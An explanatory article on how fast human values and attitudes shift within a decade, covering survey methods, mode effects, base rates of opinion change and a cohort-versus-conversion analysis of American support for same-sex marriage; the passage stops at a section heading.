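# How Fast Human Values Can Shift Within a Decade: The Empirical Evidence

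## What counts as a value and how surveys record it

Value change is a shift over time in what the members of a society consider good or important. Researchers track it mainly through opinion surveys, and they find that most attitudes in most societies barely change in ten years. A few, such as support for same-sex marriage in the United States, have shifted by tens of percentage points in that time. How far a society's values can shift in a decade therefore varies, and much of the work is finding out which of the large reported shifts really happened.

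How fast values can shift matters more if there is a fast AI transition, in which artificial intelligence takes over much of the work, communication and decision-making that people now do within a few years. If values hardly move in that time, today's surveys are a fair guide to what people will want afterwards. If values can move by thirty points, today's surveys are a poor guide, and whatever changes people's values also helps determine what they will ask AI to do.

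### Values, attitudes, norms, beliefs and behaviour

A *value* is a general, lasting priority about what is good or important, and it guides many particular judgements. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about values directly in a March 2023 poll for the Wall Street Journal. It gave 1,019 American adults a list that included hard work, patriotism, religion and money, and asked: "How important are each of the values to you personally?" (NORC, 2023).

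An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. In the same poll, NORC asked whether people favoured tax-funded vouchers to help parents pay for private or religious schools; 34% favoured them, 37% opposed them and 29% did neither.

A *norm* is a shared rule about what people may or should do, which others uphold by approving and disapproving. YouGov (2022) repeated questions from the earliest American polls, including whether all nations should agree not to bomb women and children in cities. Agreement fell from 90% in 1938 to 71% in 2022. Answers like these show how many people endorse the rule, but not whether anyone would criticize a person who broke it, which is what makes it a norm.

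A *factual belief* is a view of how the world is or will be, not of whether that is good. YouGov also asked whether countries that now have dictatorships will sooner or later become democracies, and the share who thought so had halved, from 43% in 1938 to 22%. *Behaviour* is what people do, which surveys measure only through self-reports. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether they display the flag outside their homes, 43% said yes, the same as in 1986 but down from 59% in May 1991, just after the Gulf War.

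Values and attitudes can diverge. In 2023, 58% of NORC's respondents rated tolerance for others as very important, and 43% thought society had gone too far in accepting transgender people. An attitude can also change because a belief has changed, even if the value behind it hasn't. For example, someone who cares above all about children's welfare may come to support adoption by gay couples after learning how the children fare. Even a thirty-point shift in an attitude could therefore occur without a shift in any value.

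Most data on "value change" are actually data on attitudes, because newspapers and governments pay for questions about whatever is in dispute, and questions about a particular law or group are easy to answer and repeat. Direct questions about values are also a problem because people say nearly everything is important. In the 2023 poll, 94% called hard work very or somewhat important, 91% self-fulfilment, 90% tolerance and 90% money. This leaves room for change mainly between "very" and "somewhat", and the choice of cut-off greatly affects the result. Patriotism, for example, was very important to 38% and at least somewhat important to 73%. Ratings also never require people to choose between money and tolerance, and such choices are needed to reveal priorities.

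### Cross-sections, panels and generations

A *repeated cross-section* is a survey in which researchers ask a new sample the same question each time. It shows how the population's average changes. Because respondents give their age, researchers can also follow a birth cohort (people born in the same years) as a group, by comparing people in their twenties in one survey with people in their thirties ten years later. They cannot follow individuals, so if half the population holds a view at both dates, they cannot tell whether nobody changed their mind or whether, say, a fifth of the supporters switched sides along with an equal number of opponents.

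A *panel survey* questions the same people again and again, and so records those crossings. Its weakness is that people drop out, and the ones who stay may differ from the ones who leave. A panel without new recruits also grows old with its members and misses everyone who comes of age in the meantime. (Pollsters use "panel" in a looser sense too, for a standing pool of people from which they draw a fresh sample for each poll. The Wall Street Journal poll came from such a pool, NORC's AmeriSpeak, and counts as a cross-section.)

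A change in a survey average may reflect an *age effect*, a change that comes with growing older; a *period effect*, a change that events cause in people of all ages at roughly the same time; or a *cohort effect*, a lasting difference between people born at different times. Responses to Gallup's question on national pride show a clear period effect. The share of Americans who said they were extremely proud of their nationality was 55% in January 2001, rose to 69% a year after the attacks of 11 September, and was back down to 57% by January 2007.

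Cohort effects change a society through *cohort replacement*, as older generations die and younger ones come of age. Change within adult generations is *conversion*, which researchers call intracohort change. The two are easy to confuse, as an invented country with six age groups of equal size shows. The figures are the share of each group that supports some view.

| Age group | First survey | Ten years later |
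| --- | --- | --- |
| 20s | 70% | 80% |
| 30s | 60% | 70% |
| 40s | 50% | 60% |
| 50s | 40% | 50% |
| 60s | 30% | 40% |
| 70s | 20% | 30% |
| All | 45% | 55% |

Every row in the table rises by ten points, even though each generation's figure stays the same. For example, people in their twenties at the first survey stood at 70%, and they still stand at 70% in their thirties. The whole rise can come from the oldest group, at 20%, dying and a new group, at 80%, taking its place.

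Another explanation fits the table equally well. Perhaps support for the view falls ten points with each decade that people age, while the events of this decade raised it ten points at every age, so the two effects cancel within each generation. As long as the trends are steady, neither more surveys nor a panel can distinguish the two explanations, because birth year always equals survey year minus age. Researchers need outside evidence on, for example, whether ageing itself changes the view, or they have to look for a sudden bend in the trend that slow ageing could not produce. A formula can split a total change into replacement and conversion, but its results have the same ambiguity.

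### The main series

The standard source for the United States is the General Social Survey (GSS), a repeated cross-section that NORC has run since 1972. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, staff avoid changing the wording of old questions and keep the sampling approach stable over long periods, so that differences between years reflect changes in opinion rather than in method. Gallup has polled Americans since the 1930s and asks some questions every year. A typical Gallup poll reaches about 1,000 adults by telephone, with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus four percentage points.

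The main sources for comparing values across countries are the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Between 1981 and 2014, their researchers carried out hundreds of surveys in more than 100 countries, which together hold over 90% of the world's population. The survey waves are several years apart, so a ten-year comparison for one country may rest on two or three surveys.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, in *Cultural Evolution*, used these surveys to argue that values depend on how secure people feel about survival. In his view, people who feel secure tend to favour tolerance and individual freedom, while those who feel insecure tend to favour conformity and strong leaders. He saw growing inequality as already a source of insecurity, and he expected AI, if left to market forces, to send nearly all the gains to those at the very top. He describes attitudes to homosexuality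 and gender equality as changing in two phases. Tolerance first grew slowly as younger generations replaced older ones. Once the new norm seemed dominant, pressure to conform began to favour it, and attitudes changed much faster than generational replacement alone could explain. If he is right about that pressure, some of the later, faster change may have been in what people were willing to tell interviewers rather than in their real opinions.

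### How a false shift arises

Changing a survey question can make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. The Washington Free Beacon's *News the Wall Street Journal Buried In Its Own 'America 250' Poll* points out that Americans have long given warmer answers about "free enterprise" than about "capitalism", so a pollster who swapped one term for the other between two surveys would record a change even if opinion had stayed the same. The answer options can matter as much as the wording. In 1937, 92% of Americans told Gallup they did not want a dictatorship in their country. When YouGov repeated the question in 2022, 81% said so, but the share who did want a dictatorship had risen only from 3% to 5%. The rest of the drop went to "no opinion", which YouGov thinks may be due to the survey's design.

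The order of the answer options also affects responses. People tend to favour options near the top of a list they read and the last options in a list they hear. A pollster who put "very important" first in one year and last in the next could therefore shift the result even if no respondent's views had changed. In 2023, NORC guarded against this by giving half the sample the options in reverse order, so that the order effects roughly cancel.

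A sample with the wrong mix of people can do the same. The sociologist David Eagle traced a reported religious revival in Canada to an oversample of Protestants. Suppose Protestants make up 40% of a country, and 50% of them and 20% of everyone else go to church every month. The true rate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32%. If the next sample is 60% Protestant, the measured rate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38%, and attendance appears to have risen by six points. Weighting the answers to match the true share of Protestants removes the error, provided researchers know that share and check the sample against it.

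Britain had a similar episode recently, with a different flaw in the sample. In April 2025 the Bible Society published *The Quiet Revival*, a report that drew on YouGov polling. It said church attendance had grown by 56% between 2018 and 2024, and had risen from 4% to 16% among people aged 18 to 24, according to Emma Fowle in Premier Christianity. David Voas, a specialist in research on religion, called the findings "too good to be true", according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). The Society withdrew the report in March 2026 after YouGov admitted that the sample was faulty, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* (2026). YouGov had not switched on some of its quality controls, and some respondents appear to have been fraudulent. Pew Research Center (2026) regards bogus respondents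 as mainly a problem of opt-in online polls, whose members sign themselves up; polls that recruit offline by random sampling generally avoid the problem. Pew also found that bogus respondents tend to say they voted for whoever won, so their answers don't cancel out as noise.

The British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample, shows no revival in churchgoing. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) puts weekly attendance at Christian services among adults under 35 at 5% in 2017, 3% in 2021 and 4% in 2025. NatCen also finds that attendance in the whole population fell from 8% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, and attributes the fall to the pandemic. That conclusion deserves more caution than the one about the revival, because the survey switched from home interviews to online responses in 2020. The 2018 and 2025 figures therefore come from different methods, while the flat figures since the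 switch all come from the same one.

### The dispute over the Wall Street Journal poll

The best-known recent argument over American values also centred on a switch from interviewers to web surveys. The Wall Street Journal compared NORC's 2023 results with earlier polls that had asked the same question. The Christian Science Monitor's *US values in flux?* (2023) reports that religion was very important to 62% of Americans in 1998, 48% in 2019 and 39% in 2023. The share who said the same of patriotism fell from 70% to about 60% and then to 38%. Many took the drops at face value, as the headline of Axios' *Rot of nation's core values quantified by single poll* (2023) suggests. Bill McInturff, the pollster on earlier editions, thought that political division, COVID and low economic confidence were having "a startling effect on our core values".

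The pollster Patrick Ruffini (2023), in *Why this extremely viral poll result might not be real*, suggested that the change came from how the survey was conducted. Interviewers had done the earlier polls by telephone, but 980 of the 1,019 respondents in 2023 answered online. People like to sound patriotic and public-spirited when talking to a stranger (survey researchers call this social desirability bias), and they have less reason to when answering alone on a screen. Ruffini became suspicious because the figure for community involvement had risen over the 21 years to 2019, then fell from 62% to 27% in four years with no event to explain it. He thought the 2023 answers were probably more honest, and that the mistake was comparing them directly with the earlier figures. Erin Norman made much the same case in The Hill's *Are Americans really pulling back from traditional values?* (2023).

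Evidence from outside the poll mostly favours the critics. On national pride, Gallup's share of "extremely proud" fell from 45% in 2019 to 39% in 2023, about a quarter of the fall in the Journal's patriotism figure. Even that six-point fall is close to the limit of what such polls can detect. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the margins of each, so two margins of four points give 5.7. On religion, Pew Research Center (2021) found that its web panel showed a less religious country than telephone polls did, even with identical questions. Some of the nine-point fall in religion after 2019 is therefore probably due to the polling method. The slower declines from 1998 to 2019 are easier to believe because the poll used telephone interviews for nearly all of that time.

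NORC polled for the Journal again in June 2026. The Washington Free Beacon reported that patriotism was important to 71% and belief in God to 68%, compared with 73% and 65% in 2023 for "very" and "somewhat" important combined. In its own headline, the Journal described both as losing ground, and combined shares can hide a slide from "very" to "somewhat". Over the same three years, the share of Americans who told Gallup they were "extremely" or "very" proud to be American fell from 67% to 53%. The Public Religion Research Institute's figure for pride, in Axios' *American pride has fallen off a cliff* (2026), fell from 82% in 2013 to 51% in 2026, while Gallup's fell from 85% to 53%. The large shift was therefore in an attitude to the country, and much of it came after the 2023 poll that made the headlines.

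More and more surveys face this problem as they move online. The GSS used face-to-face interviews until 2018, the web in 2021 and both in 2022 and 2024, and NORC now asks users to warn readers that changes since 2021 may come from the method. *From Face-to-Face to Push-to-Web* (2025), a study of the Social Survey Austria, separates a switch's effect on who answers (selection) from its effect on what the same person would answer (measurement). Weighting can correct some of the selection effect. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* offers separate weights for web and interviewed respondents, so that each group matches the same population totals, though NORC advises against analysing one mode alone. Running both methods side by side for a while is a better remedy. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers did this and found that the size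 of the effect differed from question to question, so no single correction would work for all of them.

### A checklist for reported shifts

A reported shift is worth believing to the extent that the answer to these questions is yes.

- Did the pollster keep the wording, the answer options and their order, and did "no opinion" stay about the same size?
- Did the method of interviewing stay the same? If not, did anyone test this very question both ways at one date?
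- Did the pollster recruit people at random, and does their mix of age, education and religion match a reliable count?
- Is the change larger than the margin of error for a difference, and does it appear at more than two dates?
- Does a series from another organisation show it too?
- If the claim is about values, did the question ask about a value?

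## The usual pace of attitude change

A shift that passes all these checks is probably real, but it may not be unusual. To judge whether it is, we need to know the base rate, which is how far attitudes normally move in a given time. Researchers have estimated it by collecting every question that pollsters repeated, including the many on which opinion barely changed. Using only the shifts that made the news would make the estimate far too high.

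### How often American opinion moves at all

The best-known count of changes in American public opinion is by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro. Their 1992 book, *The Rational Public*, covers more than 1,000 survey questions that pollsters repeated between 1935 and 1990. They had already reported the main results in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988). On 58% of 1,128 policy questions, opinion moved by less than six percentage points, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. The other questions produced 556 significant changes, 44% of which were smaller than ten points. Only 13% were 20 points or more, and these usually happened gradually over many years.

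Opinion rarely swung back and forth either. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to detect a swing, and only 31 of those showed two significant moves in opposite directions within two years, or three moves within four years. *The Rational Public?*, a later test of the same argument, reports that Canadian opinion appears to have been just as stable between 1941 and 2001.

Pollsters repeated the questions after gaps of weeks to years, and opinion had little time to change when the gap was only three months. The 58% is therefore not the share of attitudes that remain stable for a decade.

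In *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (1994), Tom Smith, then director of the GSS, instead searched the survey's results for sudden jumps in attitudes of at least ten points in one year or fifteen in two. He found 36 in about 2,600 intervals, or 1.4%. The largest was a 27-point rise in confidence in the military between 1990 and 1991, at the time of the Gulf War. Smith attributed 14 of the jumps mainly to events. He thought that up to twelve, a third of the total, came wholly or partly from changes in the survey, such as a new question order, even though the GSS takes great care over consistency.

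### Yearly rates for 670 attitudes

In *Moving a Mountain* (2017), the Stanford sociologist Michael Rosenfeld calculated yearly rates of attitude change to see how unusual the rise in support for same-sex marriage had been. He started with the more than 5,000 variables in the GSS. He kept every attitude question that interviewers had asked at least three times over at least ten years, and left out questions about people's circumstances, behaviour and experiences. That gave him 483 attitudes for 1972 to 2016. The same rule gave him another 187 from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a series of surveys of voting-age citizens, for 1952 to 2012.

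He measured the change in each attitude in four ways, ignoring its direction:

- total change, the difference in percentage points between the first survey and the last;
- percentage points per year, the slope of the straight line that best fits the results from all years;
- standard deviations per year, a similar slope that uses the full range of answers and compares the movement with how much respondents differ from one another;
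- log-odds per year, which also uses the full range of answers.

For the two measures in percentage points, he had to classify every answer as support or non-support. On same-sex marriage, he counted "neither agree nor disagree" as non-support. The table gives his GSS results on three of the measures.

| | Total change (points) | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median attitude | 5.4 | 0.24 | 0.014 |
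| Mean | 8.3 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 95th percentile | 25.4 | 0.97 | 0.047 |
| 99th percentile | 39.1 | 1.53 | 0.066 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47.6 | 1.76 | 0.066 |

At the median rate, an attitude moves 2.4 points in ten years. Two polls of 1,000 people each could not reliably detect that change, because the margin of error for the difference between them is more than four points when opinion is evenly divided. Support for legal abortion when a poor woman cannot afford more children is a typical case, falling from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016. Only one attitude in twenty moved by more than 0.97 points a year, or about ten points a decade. The ANES attitudes moved a little faster, with a median of 0.27 points a year, a mean of 0.43 and a 95th percentile of 1.43.

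Smith's average of 1.1 points a year differs from these figures because he included only the GSS series that had a linear trend, while Rosenfeld averaged over all the series he examined. More than half of the 137 series Smith examined had either no significant change or no steady direction.

Support for same-sex marriage changed more in total than any other attitude in Rosenfeld's GSS data. He attributes this mainly to gay people coming out and to Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. He calls it one of a small set of outliers because its exact rank depends on his analytical choices. Support for legalizing marijuana fell in the 1980s and then rose sharply, so its rate of change over the whole period is modest. Measured only from 1988, the year of the first GSS question on same-sex marriage, the rate for marijuana is 0.068 in log-odds, slightly above the 0.066 for same-sex marriage. If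 he had dropped neutral answers instead of counting them as non-support, several attitudes to interracial marriage would have shown a larger total change than support for same-sex marriage. In the ANES, some racial attitudes of the civil rights era changed faster than support for same-sex marriage, though none changed as much in total. For example, opinion on whether white people had a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods changed sharply between 1964 and 1976.

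These rates may understate how fast attitudes can move in a single decade. The average GSS attitude in the study spans 25 years. If an attitude moves 15 points in ten years and then stays flat for the next 15 years, its average rate is 0.6 points a year, so individual decades contain more large moves than the percentiles suggest. Rosenfeld's ten-year minimum also excludes some fast-moving questions about passing events. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, but the war itself had also changed.

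The ANES figures have an error in the other direction, because ANES staff changed question wording more often than GSS staff did. Until 1984, for example, ANES interviewers asked how people felt about "the women's liberation movement", and from 1986 about "the women's movement". Some of the apparent change in the ANES therefore comes from the new wording, so the GSS rates are the better guide.

### Log-odds per year

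Percentage points are awkward for comparing shifts that start from different levels. A view that 95% of people hold cannot gain ten points, and a rise from 2% to 7% more than triples the share of people who hold a view, while a rise from 50% to 55% increases it by only a tenth. The log-odds scale accounts for these differences in starting level.

If p is the share of people who hold a view, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of holders for each non-holder. A share of 50% gives odds of 1, 80% gives 4 and 20% gives 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for 50%, 1.39 for 80% and −1.39 for 20%. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and a rise in support is the same size on it as the matching fall in opposition. *Log-odds per year* is the change in log-odds divided by the number of years.

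Turning a yearly rate into a forecast takes three steps. An example is a view that starts at 50% and moves by 0.066 a year for ten years.

1. Convert the starting share into log-odds: ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.
2. Add the yearly rate times the number of years: 0 + 0.066 × 10 = 0.66.
3. Convert the result L back into a share with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ): 1/(1 + e^−0.66) = 0.66, or 66%.

The same steps give the other entries in this table, which shows where a view would stand after ten years.

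| Log-odds per year | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.017 (mean GSS attitude) | 12% | 54% | 91% |
| 0.047 (95th percentile) | 15% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.066 (same-sex marriage) | 18% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 88% | 99% |

A log-odds rate of 0.2 is well above the 99th percentile in both surveys, which is 0.066 in the GSS and 0.118 in the ANES. A view with log-odds rate r moves about 100 × r × p(1−p) points per year, where p is the share of people who hold it. That is 25r at 50% and 9r at 10%, so the same rate produces nearly three times as many points of change per year at 50% as at 10%. A view that moves at a constant log-odds rate therefore follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest at 50% and slow again near the top, though real attitudes may not follow this curve.

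### Two rates for same-sex marriage

Support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. In log-odds, this is a rise from −2.03 to 0.37, or 2.40 over 28 years. The rate calculated from these endpoints is 0.086 per year, which is higher than Rosenfeld's 0.066.

The endpoint figure uses only the first and last surveys, while Rosenfeld's uses every survey in between as well. The endpoint figure also counts only people who move from the three non-supporting answers into "agree" or "strongly agree". Rosenfeld used ordered logistic regression, which keeps all five answers, so a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" also affects his figure. The regression gives a single rate, which is a weighted average over the four places where the five answers can be split into a higher and a lower group.

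The second difference is probably the one that matters. Rosenfeld's line through all the surveys has a slope of 1.76 percentage points a year, slightly steeper than the 1.70 for a line between the endpoints, so the surveys in between do not seem to be why his figure is lower. More likely, opinion moved faster across the boundary between "neither" and "agree" than across the boundaries between the other answers.

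Rosenfeld calculated the GSS mean of 0.017 by his own method, so the same-sex marriage figure to compare with it is 0.066. Using 0.086 instead would make same-sex marriage look more exceptional than it was. For most other countries and periods, only percentages are available, so the endpoint figure of 0.086 is the fair comparison.

### Where the scale misleads

Log-odds exaggerate change near 0% and 100%. Rosenfeld's example is a rise from 0.1% to 1%, which probably means little or nothing. It amounts to 2.31 in log-odds, almost as much as the 28-year rise in support for same-sex marriage. In a sample of 1,000, it is a rise from one person to ten, which a few careless or fraudulent respondents could produce. A log-odds rate for any view below about 5% or above 95% is best read alongside the change in percentage points.

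A rate calculated only from endpoints can also hide a rise that later reverses. According to Rosenfeld, the share of Americans who told Gallup that civil rights or race was the most important problem facing the country rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963, the year of the March on Washington. By 1965 it was back below 20%. The 1963 rise was 2.94 in log-odds in less than a year, more than the rise in support for same-sex marriage over 28 years. Comparing only early 1963 with 1965 would show a rise of less than 15 points.

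In any case, this swing is weak evidence of a change in values. The question measures salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds, so someone who names civil rights one month may name a war or inflation the next without changing any view about race. Smith notes that answers can move 35 to 45 points in six months. The question is among the most volatile in polling, which makes it a poor guide to how fast attitudes can change.

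Attitudes can also rise and fall, though less abruptly. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, reports that only 11% of Americans thought military spending was too low as the Vietnam War was ending. The figure rose to 60% in 1980 and fell again by the middle of the decade. Even opinion on abortion, Rosenfeld's example of stability, has fluctuated. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026) finds that support for legal abortion fell in the 1980s, recovered in the 1990s and then fell again. It has since gradually recovered, and was higher in 2022 than in any other year in the series. Attitudes can therefore move within a decade even when their long-run rate of change is near zero, because much of the movement later cancels out.

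### A wider set of American trends

Michael Hout, a sociologist at New York University, examined 283 GSS variables, covering behaviour and identity as well as attitudes, that interviewers had asked about at least four times over at least twenty years, up to 2018. All of them had changed significantly, either between birth cohorts or within them. Hout had decades of data, with up to 64,000 answers to a question, so he could detect very small changes, which helps explain why his result looks so different from Page and Shapiro's. For the median variable, birth cohort and survey year together account for only about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

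For 195 of the variables, or 69%, the differences between cohorts were larger than the changes within them. This helps explain why attitudes usually change slowly. If a sixth of adults are replaced in ten years, and the newcomers differ from those who died by 15 points, the population's average moves by 2.5 points, about as much as the median GSS attitude moves in a decade. Faster change requires either a very wide gap between generations or many adults changing their minds.

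Fierce argument about an issue is a poor guide to how fast opinion on it changes. In Hout's ranking by amount of change, abortion came 237th and gun regulation 251st, close to uncontroversial topics such as happiness and belief in life after death. The four largest changes were in behaviour or circumstances: retirement, marriage, reading a newspaper and using a computer. Approval of same-sex marriage came fifth.

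The slow changes were mostly in a liberal direction. The youngest cohorts were more liberal than the oldest on 62% of opinions and attitudes, and more conservative on only 5%. Dozens of small changes in the same direction can alter a society's general outlook even if none would stand out in a poll.

### Other countries

Rosenfeld's and Hout's figures cover only the United States, a rich and fairly stable country. The World Values Survey covers many more countries, though its waves are too far apart for reliable yearly rates. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tracked answers to 40 of its questions in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Acceptance of things like divorce, homosexuality and abortion rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. A few countries moved in opposite directions. The share of people who thought obedience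 was an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan between each country's first and latest surveys. An American base rate therefore can't be used to predict the direction of change in other countries.

It may not be a good guide to the speed either. *Cultural Churn*, a preprint on 71 countries between 1989 and 2022, measures how far a country's whole pattern of answers shifted from one survey wave to the next. Its index is 0 if the answers in both waves have the same distribution, and rises as the distributions diverge. In some countries the answers shifted as much within several years as they differ between nations, while in others they hardly shifted. According to the supporting information, Canada's score was 0.004 and the average for the United States was 0.014, compared with 0.075 for Egypt, 0.081 for Latvia and 0.084 for Rwanda.

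By this measure the United States is one of the slower countries, and many of the fastest were going through upheaval. Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus, Slovakia, Hungary and Czechia all scored 0.06 or more between the survey waves of the early and late 1990s, just after communist rule ended. Countries where income, education and life expectancy improved most also tended to have higher scores, although a correlation across 71 countries does not establish the cause. Some scores rest on weak evidence. Latvia's and Rwanda's each come from a single pair of surveys, and India's jumped from 0.015 in one interval to 0.100 in the next, which could as easily reflect a change in how interviewers carried out the survey as a change in Indian values.

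Reversals seem to be fairly common abroad too. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses World Values Survey data to track cultural change in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023, as a record against which to test language models. It measures each country's movement on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Four countries barely moved, ten moved in a fairly constant direction and seven appeared to double back. The other 19 could not be classified because their samples were too small or their paths too irregular. Even two decades of surveys are often not enough to tell whether a country's values are moving in a consistent direction.

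## Same-sex marriage in the United States: changed minds or new generations

Many surveys have measured support for same-sex marriage in the United States, which makes it a good case for testing whether a fast shift came from people changing their minds or from younger generations replacing older ones. In the GSS, support rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 39% in 2008, according to Rosenfeld. Burge (2019) gives later GSS figures of 46.4% for 2010, 56.5% for 2014 and two-thirds for 2018. Gallup's figure rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and has slipped since. Calculated from the 1996 and 2022 figures, Gallup's rise is 0.073 in log-odds per year, a little slower than the 0.086 for the GSS between 1988 and 2016.

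Measured support for same-sex marriage depends on how the question is worded. In March 2013, 49% of Americans favoured allowing gays and lesbians to marry legally, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013). In a Washington Post and ABC News poll the same month, which asked whether such marriages should be legal or illegal, 58% said legal. Support rose steeply in both series over the previous ten years, so either one can be used to show the trend, as long as the two are not combined.

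In the GSS, the share of adults who did not support same-sex marriage fell from 53.6% in 2010 to 33.3% in 2018. That drop is a fifth of all adults, or 38% of the 2010 non-supporters. Burge writes that a fifth of the Americans who opposed same-sex marriage in 2010 had changed their opinion by 2018, but the fifth is a share of all adults, not of opponents. More importantly, these figures can't show how many people changed their minds, because they don't come from a panel that followed the same people. Some of the opponents of 2010 had died by 2018, and some of the supporters of 2018 had been children in 2010.

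### Firebaugh's decomposition

In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh set out a simple way to estimate the split from repeated cross-sections. Researchers fit a straight-line equation to everyone's answers:

share holding the view = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

The slope b is the yearly gain among people born in the same year. The slope c is the difference, at any one time, between people born a year apart. Conversion is b times the number of years between the first and last surveys. Replacement is c times the change in respondents' average birth year.

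Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this method to nearly 40,000 GSS interviews. They used the question about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong because the GSS has asked it since 1973, fifteen years longer than the one on marriage. They counted only "not wrong at all" as acceptance. For 2002 to 2018, they estimated b at 0.0131 and c at 0.0056.

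1. Conversion is 0.0131 × 16 years = 0.210, or 21.0 percentage points.
2. The average birth year moved forward by about 14.6 years, so replacement is 0.0056 × 14.6 = 0.082, or 8.2 points.
3. Together they come to 29.2 points, compared with an actual rise of 26.6.

The two parts don't add up exactly to the actual rise because the slopes come from lines through all the surveys, while the actual rise depends only on the first and last. Kranjac and Wagmiller divide each part by the actual rise, which gives shares of 78.9% and 30.8%, a total of more than 100%. The last column of the table instead divides each part by the sum of the two, which gives 72% and 28%, because these shares are easier to compare across periods.

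| Period | Actual change (points) | Conversion | Replacement | Conversion as share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 | – |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 66% |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 72% |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 61% |

Acceptance barely rose before 1991 because two changes nearly cancelled out. Newer generations were more accepting than the ones they replaced, but each generation was becoming less accepting over time. The straight lines fit this period poorly, since they imply a rise of only 0.2 points when the actual rise was 3.5.

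After 1991, replacement and conversion both made attitudes more accepting. Replacement sped up moderately, from 2.7 points a decade before 1991 to 5.1 after 2002. Over the same period, conversion went from −2.6 points a decade to 8.7 and then 13.1. Attitudes therefore began to change fast mainly because adults who had been growing more hostile started to become more accepting.

Replacement partly reflects the different characteristics of newer generations. When Kranjac and Wagmiller accounted for changes in education, churchgoing, political views and other characteristics, the replacement effect for the whole period shrank by 46%, but the estimate for conversion hardly changed.

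### Other estimates and why they differ

In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, Baunach (2011) attributed about two-thirds of the change in opinion on same-sex marriage to people changing their minds and a third to newer generations replacing older ones. For *The Big Shift*, Third Way, a think tank that favoured same-sex marriage, combined 98 polls totalling more than 128,000 responses. Support rose 16 points between 2004 and 2011, from 30% to 46%. It rose 12 points among people born in the same year, so Third Way attributed 75% of the increase to changed minds. Third Way chose 2004 as the starting point because support was unusually low that year, so some of the 12 points may be a recovery from a temporary dip.

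Twenge and Blake (2020) used a different method in *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* and reached a similar conclusion, that the rise was primarily a period effect. They fitted an age-period-cohort model, which tries to estimate separate effects for age, date and generation, to 13,483 GSS responses from 1988 and from 2004 to 2018.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Replacement is fairly steady, so its share of the change shrinks when conversion speeds up. An average over 45 years, which includes two decades of negative conversion, therefore gives replacement a larger share than an average over the years after 2002. The estimates also use different questions, and someone can disapprove of gay sex but still think gay couples should be allowed to marry.

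Statistical choices matter less for the recent period than for the long one. Kranjac and Wagmiller repeated their analysis using all four answers to the question instead of only "not wrong at all". Conversion still came to 78% of the actual change for 2002 to 2018, but the figure for 1973 to 2018 fell from 58% to 52%.

### What the models cannot identify

The age-period-cohort model has a deeper problem, because anyone's age is the survey year minus their birth year. Suppose that support changes by α points with each year of age, by π points with each calendar year and by γ points with each later year of birth. Then

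α × age + π × year + γ × birth year = (π + α) × year + (γ − α) × birth year

Firebaugh's b is therefore π + α, and his c is γ − α. Survey data can determine these two combinations but not the three separate effects, so different sets of effects fit the data equally well. For 2002 to 2018, b is 1.31 points a year and c is 0.56. If ageing has no effect, the period effect is 1.31 and the cohort effect is 0.56. If each year of age makes people 0.3 points less accepting, the period effect is 1.61 and the cohort effect is 0.26.

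Anyone who reports three separate effects has therefore added an assumption, often without stating it. Ekstam (2021), in *The Liberalization of American Attitudes to Homosexuality*, shows that published studies disagree about how much generations matter because they make different assumptions. Twenge and Blake's result also depends on such an assumption.

The split between conversion and replacement is more reliable, because b measures how far each generation's average moved, regardless of the cause. But b cannot separate the effects of events from those of ageing. Kranjac and Wagmiller think people became less accepting before 1991 because they were getting older, while Rosenfeld thinks American society was making everyone more hostile. The slope of −0.26 points a year fits both explanations. Immigration and unequal death rates can also shift a generation's average without anyone changing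 their mind, although Third Way thinks their effect was tiny.

The sudden change in trend in the early 1990s helps to separate the effect of events from that of ageing. *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* explains that if ageing changed people's views, the change would appear at about the same age in every generation. According to Rosenfeld, groups with average ages of about 60, 40 and 20 all began to grow more accepting around 1992. Between Kranjac and Wagmiller's first two periods, b rose from −0.26 to 0.87 points a year. If the effect of ageing was the same in both periods, the period effect must have risen by 1.13 points a year, whatever its initial value. Something that happened or began in the early 1990s changed how adults of all ages saw homosexuality.

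### Following the same people

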